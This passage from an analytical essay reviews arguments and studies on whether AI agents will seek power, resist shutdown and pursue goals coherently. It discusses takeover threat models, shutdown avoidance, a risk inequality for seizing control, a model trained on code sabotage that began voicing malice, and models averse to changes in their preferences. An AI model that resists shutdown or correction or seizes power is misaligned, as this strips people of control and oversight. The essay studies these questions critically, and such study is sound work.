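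Carlsmith contrasts this with someone who wants to make one paperclip and to spend the next week with their family. If taking over the world required a month away from home, they would make the paperclip, accept a small chance that it didn't exist, and stay with their family. An AI with more than one goal might make a similar choice, unless it was powerful enough to take over the world without giving up anything else it wanted.

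## Does the usefulness of power show that capable agents will pursue it?

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis moves from what would be useful to what agents will do. Survival and resources would help with most final goals, so he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this inference needs much more support than it has received. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he separates three claims, which for power come to this:

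1. Power would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its own.

Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money in a milder way, since he hopes to get paid every month. Hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

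The bank example shows that whether an agent will steal depends on more than its use for money. But AI systems may not have Thorstad's scruples. Omohundro's chess robot would rob the bank, because it values only winning at chess.

Someone who accepts Carlsmith's argument could answer that misaligned systems are the ones that lack scruples. But a misaligned system can be harmless, as the coin agent was. According to Thorstad, the argument requires systems that either give far too little weight to human disempowerment or value something else so much that a feasible amount of it would outweigh that harm.

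Under the second possibility, greater capability can lead an AI to seize power even if its values stay the same. Suppose an AI values each paperclip at 1 and human control of the world at 1 billion. If seizing control would let it make a million extra paperclips, it leaves people in charge. If it later becomes capable enough to make 10 billion extra that way, it takes over. This happens only if each additional paperclip keeps adding value. An AI that didn't care about paperclips beyond the first million would leave people in charge no matter how many it could make.

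### Counting reward functions

A theorem about which actions best serve most goals might seem to supply the missing support, and Alex Turner, the critic of the coffee robot debate who writes as TurnTrout, set out to prove one. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function R gives every state a number. Later rewards count for less, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest expected total of these discounted rewards.

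Write V*(s) for that highest total when the agent starts in state s. Turner and colleagues define the agent's power in s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is how well an agent could do, on average, with a randomly drawn goal.

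Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down must stay in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The central result is that if one action leads to a part of the environment containing a copy of everything a second action leads to, and perhaps more, then the first action is at least as good under most reward functions. "Most" here means that, for any reward function, among all the ways of shuffling its rewards across the states, at least as many make the first action better as make the second better.

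*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a simple example. In the video game Pac-Man, the player can turn left and die to a ghost, or turn right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Turning right is best in four of the six possible orders, because those orders put the 10 on a fruit.

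Such a count usually favors staying on, because an agent that has shut down can't reach anything else. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown when the discount factor γ is close to 1, meaning the agent cares about the long run. The proof doesn't assume a survival instinct, so the result counters LeCun and Zador's suggestion that self-preservation has to come from evolution.

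Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other people's expense. They also show that an action can lead to more power and still usually not be the best one. In one small environment, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the alternative leads to a state with power 2/3, yet the first action has only a one-in-three probability of being optimal for a randomly drawn reward function.

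### Two doors

A smaller case shows what the count can and can't predict. An agent stands in front of two doors. The first leads to shutdown. Behind the second, the agent can choose any one of n further outcomes. Draw a reward for each of the n + 1 outcomes independently, from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/(n + 1) and the second door is best with probability

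n / (n + 1).

That probability is 2/3 with two outcomes behind the second door, as in Pac-Man, and 9/10 with nine. It approaches 1 as the number of outcomes behind that door grows.

Now suppose the developers train their agents to value shutdown, and that it becomes the top-ranked outcome in 90% of them. (In a useful agent it would come first only when somebody asks for it, since otherwise the agent would switch itself off at once.) The share of agents for which each assumption makes the second door best is:

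| Outcomes behind the second door | Rewards drawn at random | Shutdown ranked first in 90% of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 10% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 10% |

The result reverses, and extra outcomes no longer make a difference. The theorem is still true of these agents. If you shuffled the rewards of one that ranks shutdown first, n out of every n + 1 shuffled versions would choose the second door, but nobody trained those versions.

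Turner and colleagues recognise the problem. They note that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though this may be hard. If they are right, the danger is likely because training is difficult, and the theorem doesn't measure that difficulty. Thorstad (2024) makes the same complaint in general terms in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. People want to know what will happen given the choices designers will really make, and a theorem that assumes nothing about designers shows at most that designers need to use some judgement.

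He also gives a human example, in which someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those values to the four actions, 18 rank a crime first. Nobody would infer that this person had a three in four chance of becoming a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make them more dangerous. This is a fair objection to the counting, but it relies on what we already know about people's upbringing, and we know less about what AI training produces.

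Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the outcomes are divided. He imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 99 such states and the alternative leads to nine outcomes, independent random rewards favour Dreamland with probability 99/108, or about 92%. If the count were a good guide to behaviour, developers could make most agents safe by adding enough harmless states.

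Someone defending the theorem could say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between 41 sheep and 42. Thorstad has sympathy for this answer, but accepting it means abandoning the method of counting states. An agent may also see little difference between many of the outcomes behind the other door. The relevant number is how many outcomes differ in ways the agent cares about, and that depends on its goal. A paperclip maximiser would treat all the outcomes in Dreamland as the same, because none contains paperclips, and would stay out. Dreamland is therefore a good objection to the counting argument, but not to Russell's point about the coffee robot, which starts from a particular goal.

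Thorstad describes an older theorem that deals with resources directly. It comes from a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which the universe consists of separate regions and an agent adds up the value of what happens in each. The agent is willing to strip resources from a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to do so if it can use them better elsewhere. That would be disastrous for people living in the stripped region. But the result assumes that the agent doesn't care about the region, and supporting Thorstad's third claim requires a reason to expect that indifference.

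### What training adds

Real agents rarely find an optimal policy, and they get their goals from training. Two later papers extend the theorem in these directions.

Turner and Tadepalli show that agents needn't be optimal. They consider any procedure that takes some settings, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is "retargetable" from A to B if rearranging the settings can switch its choice from A to B. If every setting that leads to A has n rearrangements that lead to B, and these are all different, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. For example, a procedure might choose death if its setting is 1 and survival if it is 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. It doesn't maximise anything, but five times as many settings lead to survival as to death. A procedure that chose death whatever its setting would not be retargetable, so the theorem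 wouldn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently good ones will train agents to seek power under most reward functions. For example, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has a key in the first room and a sword several rooms away. Suppose an agent is rewarded for the items it is carrying at the end. An agent trained with DQN, a weak algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, even if the rewards for the key and the sword are swapped. An agent trained with an algorithm that explores well enough stays for the key when the key is worth more and leaves for the sword when the sword is worth more.

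This plausibly explains why today's weak systems might tell us little about later ones. An algorithm can't train an agent to resist shutdown if it can't find the necessary sequence of actions. But developers can use the same flexibility, because they choose the reward, and a strong algorithm can learn to go for the sword under one reward and to stay put under another. The theorem, like the original, gives every setting equal weight. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that people will build power-seeking agents, and that they are no cause for concern if an AI is aligned with human interests.

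The other extension allows for training that covers only some situations. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider all the goals that would have produced the same behaviour in training. For the coin agent described earlier, these include reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end during training. Training can't separate these goals, so they assume that the agent learns one of them at random.

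They then place the agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or go on to states it has never visited. Suppose it could keep returning to any of n of these states. The proof works by swapping rewards:

- Take a goal that fits the training and makes shutdown the best choice.
- Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the n states. The new goal also fits the training, because neither state appeared there.
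- Avoiding shutdown is best under the new goal.
- There are n possible swaps, and each gives a different goal.

So for every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least n favour avoiding it. The share that favours avoiding shutdown is therefore at least n/(n + 1), the same as for the two doors.

Part of the advantage comes from repetition. In this model the agent collects the reward for shutdown once, but it can collect other rewards repeatedly. With γ = 0.9, if the agent enters a state at the next step and never leaves, that state's reward counts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times. The reward for shutdown would have to be ten times as large as that state's reward to match the total.

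The theorem is a good argument against the view that perfect behaviour in training guarantees good behaviour elsewhere. If training doesn't include shutdown, it can't rule out goals that would make an agent resist being shut down. But the proof doesn't apply when developers include shutdown in training, because swapping shutdown's reward might then change how the agent behaves during it.

The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is harder to accept. The coin agent kept doing nearly what it had practised. That is one small case, but it suggests that training favours some compatible goals over others. The theorem doesn't show whether training favours goals that tolerate shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar list random choice among the assumptions they would like others to investigate, along with the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all.

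### If nobody knows the agent's goals

The philosopher Christian Tarsney also starts from ignorance, but he does not use the Markov model or its rewards. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it with fixed probabilities at others, and every path ends in a final outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, which is a substantial assumption to make about real AI systems.

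Tarsney describes ignorance of the agent's goals with three conditions. First, the probabilities are symmetric, meaning that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities in a different order. Second, no range of possible utilities has zero probability. Third, the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

At each point in the tree, the agent can bring about a certain set of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney treats a larger set as more power. Suppose one branch offers everything another does and more. An agent with unknown goals is then more likely than not to take the first branch. (It tosses a coin if the two are equally good.) If that branch extends the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it. Extra money or computing power might come close to this, since they can improve the odds of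 success at almost anything.

Survival fits the same pattern, with a little idealisation. An agent that survives can still do nothing, which is all an agent that no longer exists can do, but it also has other options.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, warns that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition, and saying so is uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results also concern agents that must give something up to gain power. If a branch extends an agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. This prediction isn't true by definition, but it doesn't specify how large a risk the agent would take.

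Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and here the prediction often fails. Suppose a company will send a worker to one of four cities. The worker may veto one city, which leaves each of the others with a chance of 1/3. Or the worker may ask for one city, which then has a chance of 1/2, while the others have 1/6 each. The chance of getting a city the worker likes is:

| | Veto one city | Ask for one city |
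|---|---|---|
| Worker who dislikes only one city | 100% | 83% |
| Worker who likes only one city | 33% | 50% |

A worker who is easy to please wants the veto, while one who is hard to please wants the request. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict which one a worker with unknown tastes will choose. Tarsney uses this kind of case to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power could always predict which one an agent is more likely to choose. To rank the remaining cases, you need to know something about the agent's goals or how it came to have them.

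Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion from a similar starting point. He finds that even if an agent's basic desires are random, instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep its options open. He doesn't think it biases the agent towards seeking power. Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with. Whether it does depends on the situation, since a conqueror loses trading partners but also loses people who could stop it.

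*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the bias towards preserving desires. It argues that an agent doesn't fail at pursuing its goal by abandoning it, because afterwards it no longer has that goal. This argument seems to leave out the moment before the change, when, as Häggström argued, the agent still judges the new goal by its present one.

The convergence thesis is that power promotes most goals, so it depends on what promoting a goal means. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines accounts based on probability and on an action's fit with a goal, and argues that neither kind supports dangerous instrumental convergence.

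If promoting a goal means raising the probability of achieving it, then whether an action promotes a goal depends on what it is compared with. Suppose robbing a bank gives someone a 5% chance of becoming rich, while staying in bed gives a 1% chance and starting a business gives 20%. Robbery raises the chance compared with staying in bed but lowers it compared with starting the business. This is a problem for informal statements of the thesis, including Bostrom's. It is less of a problem for Tarsney's version, in which the agent compares the expected utility of all its available actions and takes the best one.

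### When nearly absolute power is within reach

Tarsney's proof about incomplete rankings matters less for an agent that could gain almost complete control. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so an agent that has it can do everything it could have done in any other position. The veto and the request were hard to compare because each offered something the other didn't, but every worker would find choosing the city outright at least as good as either. Nobody is likely to have absolute power in practice, but Tarsney shows that power close to it is nearly as attractive.

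How much an agent would risk for it depends on what it can expect otherwise. Set the utility of the agent's best outcome at 1 and the utility of a failed attempt at 0. Let p be the chance of failure, and u the utility the agent expects if it leaves power alone. An attempt is then worth 1 − p, which is better than u when

p < 1 − u.

Suppose taking control is worth 1 to an agent if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that expects 0.2 if it leaves people in control would try at any risk of failure below 80%, while one that expects 0.95 would try only if the risk were below 5%. So a highly capable agent might leave people in control because it is already getting nearly everything it wants, but that reason weakens as its chance of failure shrinks.

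The prediction that agents will pursue power is more useful for very capable agents, since only they would have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Its usefulness also depends on the agent's rivals. Tarsney says that if even the strongest agents can't hope for such control, and seeking power is risky and closes off other things they want, we may learn little about what they will do from the usefulness of power.

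He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. Their developers might succeed in giving them an aversion to seeking power, or values that would make their power harmless. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. But developers aren't in that position, because they can try to train the aversion. He also points out that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. The calculation in the two-door case needs the same caution, because if one unsafe agent can cause a catastrophe, it is little comfort that 90% of agents would accept shutdown.

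An agent's power also doesn't always come at other people's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer to one another, one agent's power tends to limit another's. To predict that an agent's power will harm people, we therefore also have to assume that it will come into conflict with them.

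### From conflict to destruction

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne tried to supply that premise. They discuss an argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity. By "destroy" they mean causing extinction, a drastic fall in the population, or the loss of people's ability to control their own destiny, at any time in the next few thousand years. Humanity could survive if the systems had goals that didn't lead them to destroy it. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humanity will survive this way, partly because they expect people to build AI workers to benefit some humans over others, which will bring the systems into conflict with humans.

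Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, answers that this description also fits nation-states, which pursue long-term goals, favour their own citizens and come into serious conflict with other people. These traits alone give us little reason to think an extremely powerful state would destroy humanity. To predict that convincingly, you would need to explain how the conflict would lead to destruction, perhaps by discussing nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them. Svarc finds no comparable account for AI.

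Svarc makes a similar point about instrumental convergence. A father needs some power and resources to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always try to get more. The thesis doesn't specify how much power an agent will seek or what it would give up to get it. More capable agents may use more resources, but they may also have more varied goals, including deference to people or a wish to avoid violence. For the argument to work, pursuing power would have to be an AI's best way of achieving everything it cares about, across a wide range of plausible goals, even when that destroys humanity. This requirement is close to Thorstad's third claim, and Svarc is right that Bostrom's thesis doesn't establish it.

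Cappelen and colleagues accept much of this and say they never meant to prove that alignment will fail, but they give two reasons why the comparison with states is less reassuring than it looks. States keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires roughly comparable power, and people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues also see a serious risk that, over thousands of years, states themselves will cause an extinction-level catastrophe.

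The argument from deterrence is strong, and it shows why capability matters, since a conflict that could be harmless between equals could be deadly once one side has nothing to fear. But deterrence isn't the only thing that keeps states from destroying one another. Monaco couldn't deter France, yet France leaves it alone. The French presumably don't want to conquer Monaco, and other countries' reaction would hurt France if it did. If humanity were weaker than an AI, it would similarly depend on what the AI wanted or on what others could do to the AI.

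Cappelen and colleagues also suggest adding assumptions about the conditions in which AI systems will exist. For example, people might constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better models, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. A desire for power or survival would then be more likely to lead to catastrophe. In the inequality for near-absolute power, bad treatment lowers u, the utility an AI can expect if it doesn't seek power, and so raises the risk it would accept to gain control.

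Cappelen and colleagues break the resulting estimate into three parts: how likely an AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. If someone put these at 80%, 30% and 20%, the chance of a catastrophe by this route would be 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 5%. Cappelen and colleagues say they need only a few percentage points from this route, because convergence is one of several reasons they give for doubting that alignment will succeed. The usefulness of power is relevant mainly to the first number. The second depends largely on people, and the third on how capable the AI is and what else it values.

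## Does greater capability make systems pursue goals more consistently?

An AI has a use for power only if it has goals, and it can carry out a long plan only if it keeps them. Tarsney assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives it a goal at all. Neither assumption is obviously true of today's models, which can give different answers to the same question on different tries. Many people who worry about power-seeking expect this to change. They think more capable systems will be more coherent, meaning that their behaviour will more closely fit the consistent pursuit of one set of goals.

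### Sure losses

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* asks why an advanced AI would care about expected utility, which might be just an academic fashion. The usual answer is that agents with inconsistent preferences are easy to exploit.

Suppose a shopping agent prefers a red bicycle to a blue one, a blue one to a green one, and a green one to a red one. It will pay $1 to swap a bicycle for one it prefers. It starts with the red bicycle, and a dealer sells it the green one, then the blue one, then the red one. The agent is back where it started but $3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. Training penalises such losses, so training should remove the inconsistencies that cause them. The argument is that if this process goes far enough, the agent will behave like an expected utility maximiser.

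In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney mentions this as a possible justification for his assumption, but he is sceptical of it and cites critical work by Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) discusses the theorems people usually have in mind, which prove that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, it acts as if it maximised expected utility. Thornley points out that they don't prove that every agent that fails these conditions is liable to choose a strategy when a plainly better one is available.

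One of the conditions is that the agent can rank any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Imagine someone who can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome. She prefers Paris with a $1,000 bonus to Paris without it, but she can't rank Paris with the bonus against Rome either. No set of scores fits these preferences, because Paris and Rome would need equal scores, and then the bonus would put Paris ahead. She might swap Paris with the bonus for Rome, then Rome for Paris without it, and lose the bonus. But nobody can exploit her if she never accepts anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under that rule, she stays in Rome after the first swap because she has already turned down Paris with the bonus.

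*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up by another writer, states the general claim more precisely and offers a proof that it is false. The bicycle argument still holds, since a dealer can take money from an agent whose preferences go in a circle. But training removes only the inconsistencies that reduce performance during training, and many do not, as Bostrom said of agents that never meet a clever bookmaker.

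Consistency also doesn't make an agent dangerous. A trading system that values profit, but values never lying more, can be perfectly consistent. It will earn less than a dishonest one, but it prefers that to lying.

### Training for success

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to pursue goals persistently. This claim doesn't depend on the theorems above.

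Suppose an agent has to move a company's records to a new database, but the password is wrong, then the disk is full, then the server crashes. If training rewards the agent only when the records arrive, it strengthens whatever habits get the agent past these obstacles, such as trying another method and checking whether the job is done. Those habits are useful for almost any task, so the agent will probably use them on new ones.

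This argument is convincing about persistence, and companies want persistent agents. It is less informative about what an agent will persist in. An agent could work persistently at whatever its user asks and still stop when told to. The danger is that it may treat a supervisor's refusal as one more obstacle. Whether it does depends on what else its training rewarded or penalised.

### The hot mess study

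In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether smarter systems are less coherent. The idea came from a survey that one of them had published in 2023, in which separate groups of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence and by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

To measure this in AI models, the researchers gave a model the same question at least 30 times and compared its answers with the correct one. They divided its error into two parts:

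error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. If the right answer is A, a model that always answers C has only bias, while one whose answers vary among A, B, C and D has high variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by error. Incoherence is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

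They used two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge). They also used SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software bugs, and asked models safety questions, including some about wanting to survive. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models were strong in the summer of 2025, when the work was done, but are now far behind the best.

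On every task, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This might be only because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the answers to each GPQA question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was much more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence slightly in most cases. Averaging several answers helped more, since the average of ten answers has about a tenth of the variance. But an agent can't average over actions it can't undo, such as deleting the wrong file.

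Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU, and on easy questions their errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as incoherent or slightly more so, though this trend was noisy.

The result was clearer in an artificial task. The researchers trained small models of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the models' ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

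Incoherence in this sense can rise while a model improves in every way. Take two invented models:

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75 |
| Stronger model | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.06 = 0.83 |

The stronger model's answers vary less and are closer to the truth on average. It counts as more incoherent only because its bias² fell more than its variance did (75% versus 58%).

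Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about AI that consistently pursues a badly chosen goal it was trained to pursue.

### What scattered errors say about goals

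The study soon drew criticism on the forum LessWrong, where RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the word "incoherence" misleads readers. Under the study's definition, a broken program that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent, and a superhuman system with tiny errors could be highly incoherent and still take over the world. RobertM also thinks that, contrary to the study's reading, the results suggest incoherence tends to fall as models get larger. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell with size on four of five groups of questions.

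One of the researchers conceded much of this in a comment on the post. The researcher said a better name for what they had measured would be something like the consistency of errors across attempts, and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The team revised its blog post. Sohl-Dickstein, who ran the original survey, defended the central idea. He said companies work hard to reduce their models' errors but make no real effort to change how those errors divide into bias and variance. The study is about how a very good but imperfect model will fail.

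An average over many questions can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a model has an error of 0.2 on each of 100 questions, for a total of 20, all of it variance. On one further question it does the same harmful thing every time, with an error of 1, all of it bias. Its incoherence, the share of total error due to variance, is 20 / 21, or about 95%. Someone who saw only that figure would expect the model's failures to be accidents, and would be wrong about the one question where it is reliably harmful.

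*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* disputes the finding about reasoning length. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one. If so, longer answers would vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. The correlation between length and variation would be real, but we could learn little about the models from it.

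A commenter on RobertM's post made the best case for the study's relevance. Many people fear that an AI's skills will carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. Such a system would competently pursue the wrong thing, as the coin agent did, and its errors would be consistent. Inconsistent errors are therefore some evidence against that fear. The evidence is weak because most of the tests had a known right answer and gave the models little reason to aim for any other. Varied wrong answers to chemistry questions don't show what a model would do if it could avoid being shut down.

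Other commenters thought the study had missed the kind of coherence that companies are paying for. They argued that solving a new problem in many steps requires pursuing the same aim throughout, and that a data centre full of geniuses would be useless if they couldn't stick to a project. This argument is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's point, and it is compatible with the study's results, since an agent can finish longer and longer projects while its remaining failures follow no consistent pattern.

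### Preferences that fit together

A model could make scattered mistakes and still have stable preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders.

They then looked for scores that would explain a model's choices. Each outcome x has a score that varies from one occasion to another, with average μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The model's chance of choosing x over y is

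P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better such scores predict choices that the researchers held back, the more coherent the preferences.

The fit improved as models got larger. Circular preferences, like those about the bicycles, fell to less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

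Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Larger models were also more averse to having their preferences changed later, as Bostrom would expect of an agent with goals. The results on power were more reassuring. Larger models generally had a stronger dislike of outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, and their liking for other kinds of power didn't change with capability. Evidently, a model's preferences can become more consistent without favoring power more.

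Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting scores to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. They took 100 of the same outcomes and used an AI model to write three worse and three better versions of each. A model that prefers the original to some unrelated outcome should also prefer the better versions to that outcome. The researchers compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes and checked whether the tested model ever became less likely to choose a version as the versions got better.

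On average, models passed this test in only 59.5% of cases, although they ranked the versions correctly about 97% of the time when comparing them with each other. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the largest model wasn't the most consistent, and reasoning before answering helped a great deal:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
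| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. If each of the six steps up were in order 92% of the time, independently of the others, all six would be in order about 61% of the time. So the average result is compatible with preferences that are mostly orderly. Ajavi and colleagues also note that companies often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Their results still count against a simple rule that bigger models have more coherent values. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%, but a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the full GPT-5.4.

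Even coherent preferences may not motivate a model to act. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found scores that predicted seven models' choices with 94% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

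Other AI models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the entries written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models that wrote the entries had room to improve, since urging them to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time.

This is good evidence that a ranking on a questionnaire isn't the same as a goal. But a conscientious translator would also do equally good work whichever charity benefited, so the result doesn't show that the preferences have no effect. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier research in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused. The models they tested also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, and those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for which no cause was mentioned. Some of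 what models value does affect how they act, but we can't tell which parts from the questionnaire alone.

### Acting out a character

Models may have fairly stable preferences for a simpler reason. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest that an AI assistant is something like a character in a story. Language models first learn to predict text. To predict what a person in a novel or an online argument will say next, a model has to represent what that person believes and wants, so it learns to imitate many different characters. Developers then train it further on conversations, which selects and refines one character, the helpful Assistant. On this account, the goals users encounter are mostly the Assistant's.

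The account explains some odd results. When researchers trained a model to slip security flaws into code that users had asked for, it also began to say it wanted to harm people or take over the world, though nothing in the training mentioned either. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways, so the training made a malicious character a better fit. If the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, the training doesn't have this effect, because a decent programmer might supply it.

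Researchers have also found signs of this inside GPT-4o. The feature that most strongly controlled the malicious behaviour was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

The findings about preferences fit too. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences are more alike, and suspect this is because the models learned from similar text. Ajavi and colleagues found that models were most consistent about protecting life and species, and least consistent about religion and personal freedom, on which human writers disagree.

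If the account is right, a stronger model should play its character more consistently. Marks and colleagues attribute some contradictions to limited ability. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, answered no and then corrected itself, and they compare the model to an actor who has received conflicting directions. Greater capability should reduce such lapses, but it wouldn't determine whether the character was kind or ruthless. It would make a decent character more dependable and a resentful one more effective at acting on its resentment. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition and paranoia, and they recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text.

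They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, the underlying model might have alien goals of its own and play the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. At the other, it might have no goals and run the character as a computer runs a program.

One experiment is hard to explain on the second view. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide whether the model would do a task it likes (heads) or work out how to poison a city's water supply (tails). When the model continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before the training that produces the Assistant, the same model usually gave the two about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote as the user. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles which view is right.

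Training by reward could make the account less accurate. Programs that learned chess and Go from scratch had no human games to imitate, so their pursuit of victory can't have come from a character. More of this training gives language models more opportunity to acquire goals that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues accept this, but say the account didn't become noticeably less useful during 2025, when companies greatly increased such training. They think it might fail for AI trained on work unlike anything people do, such as directly running machinery in hundreds of factories at once.

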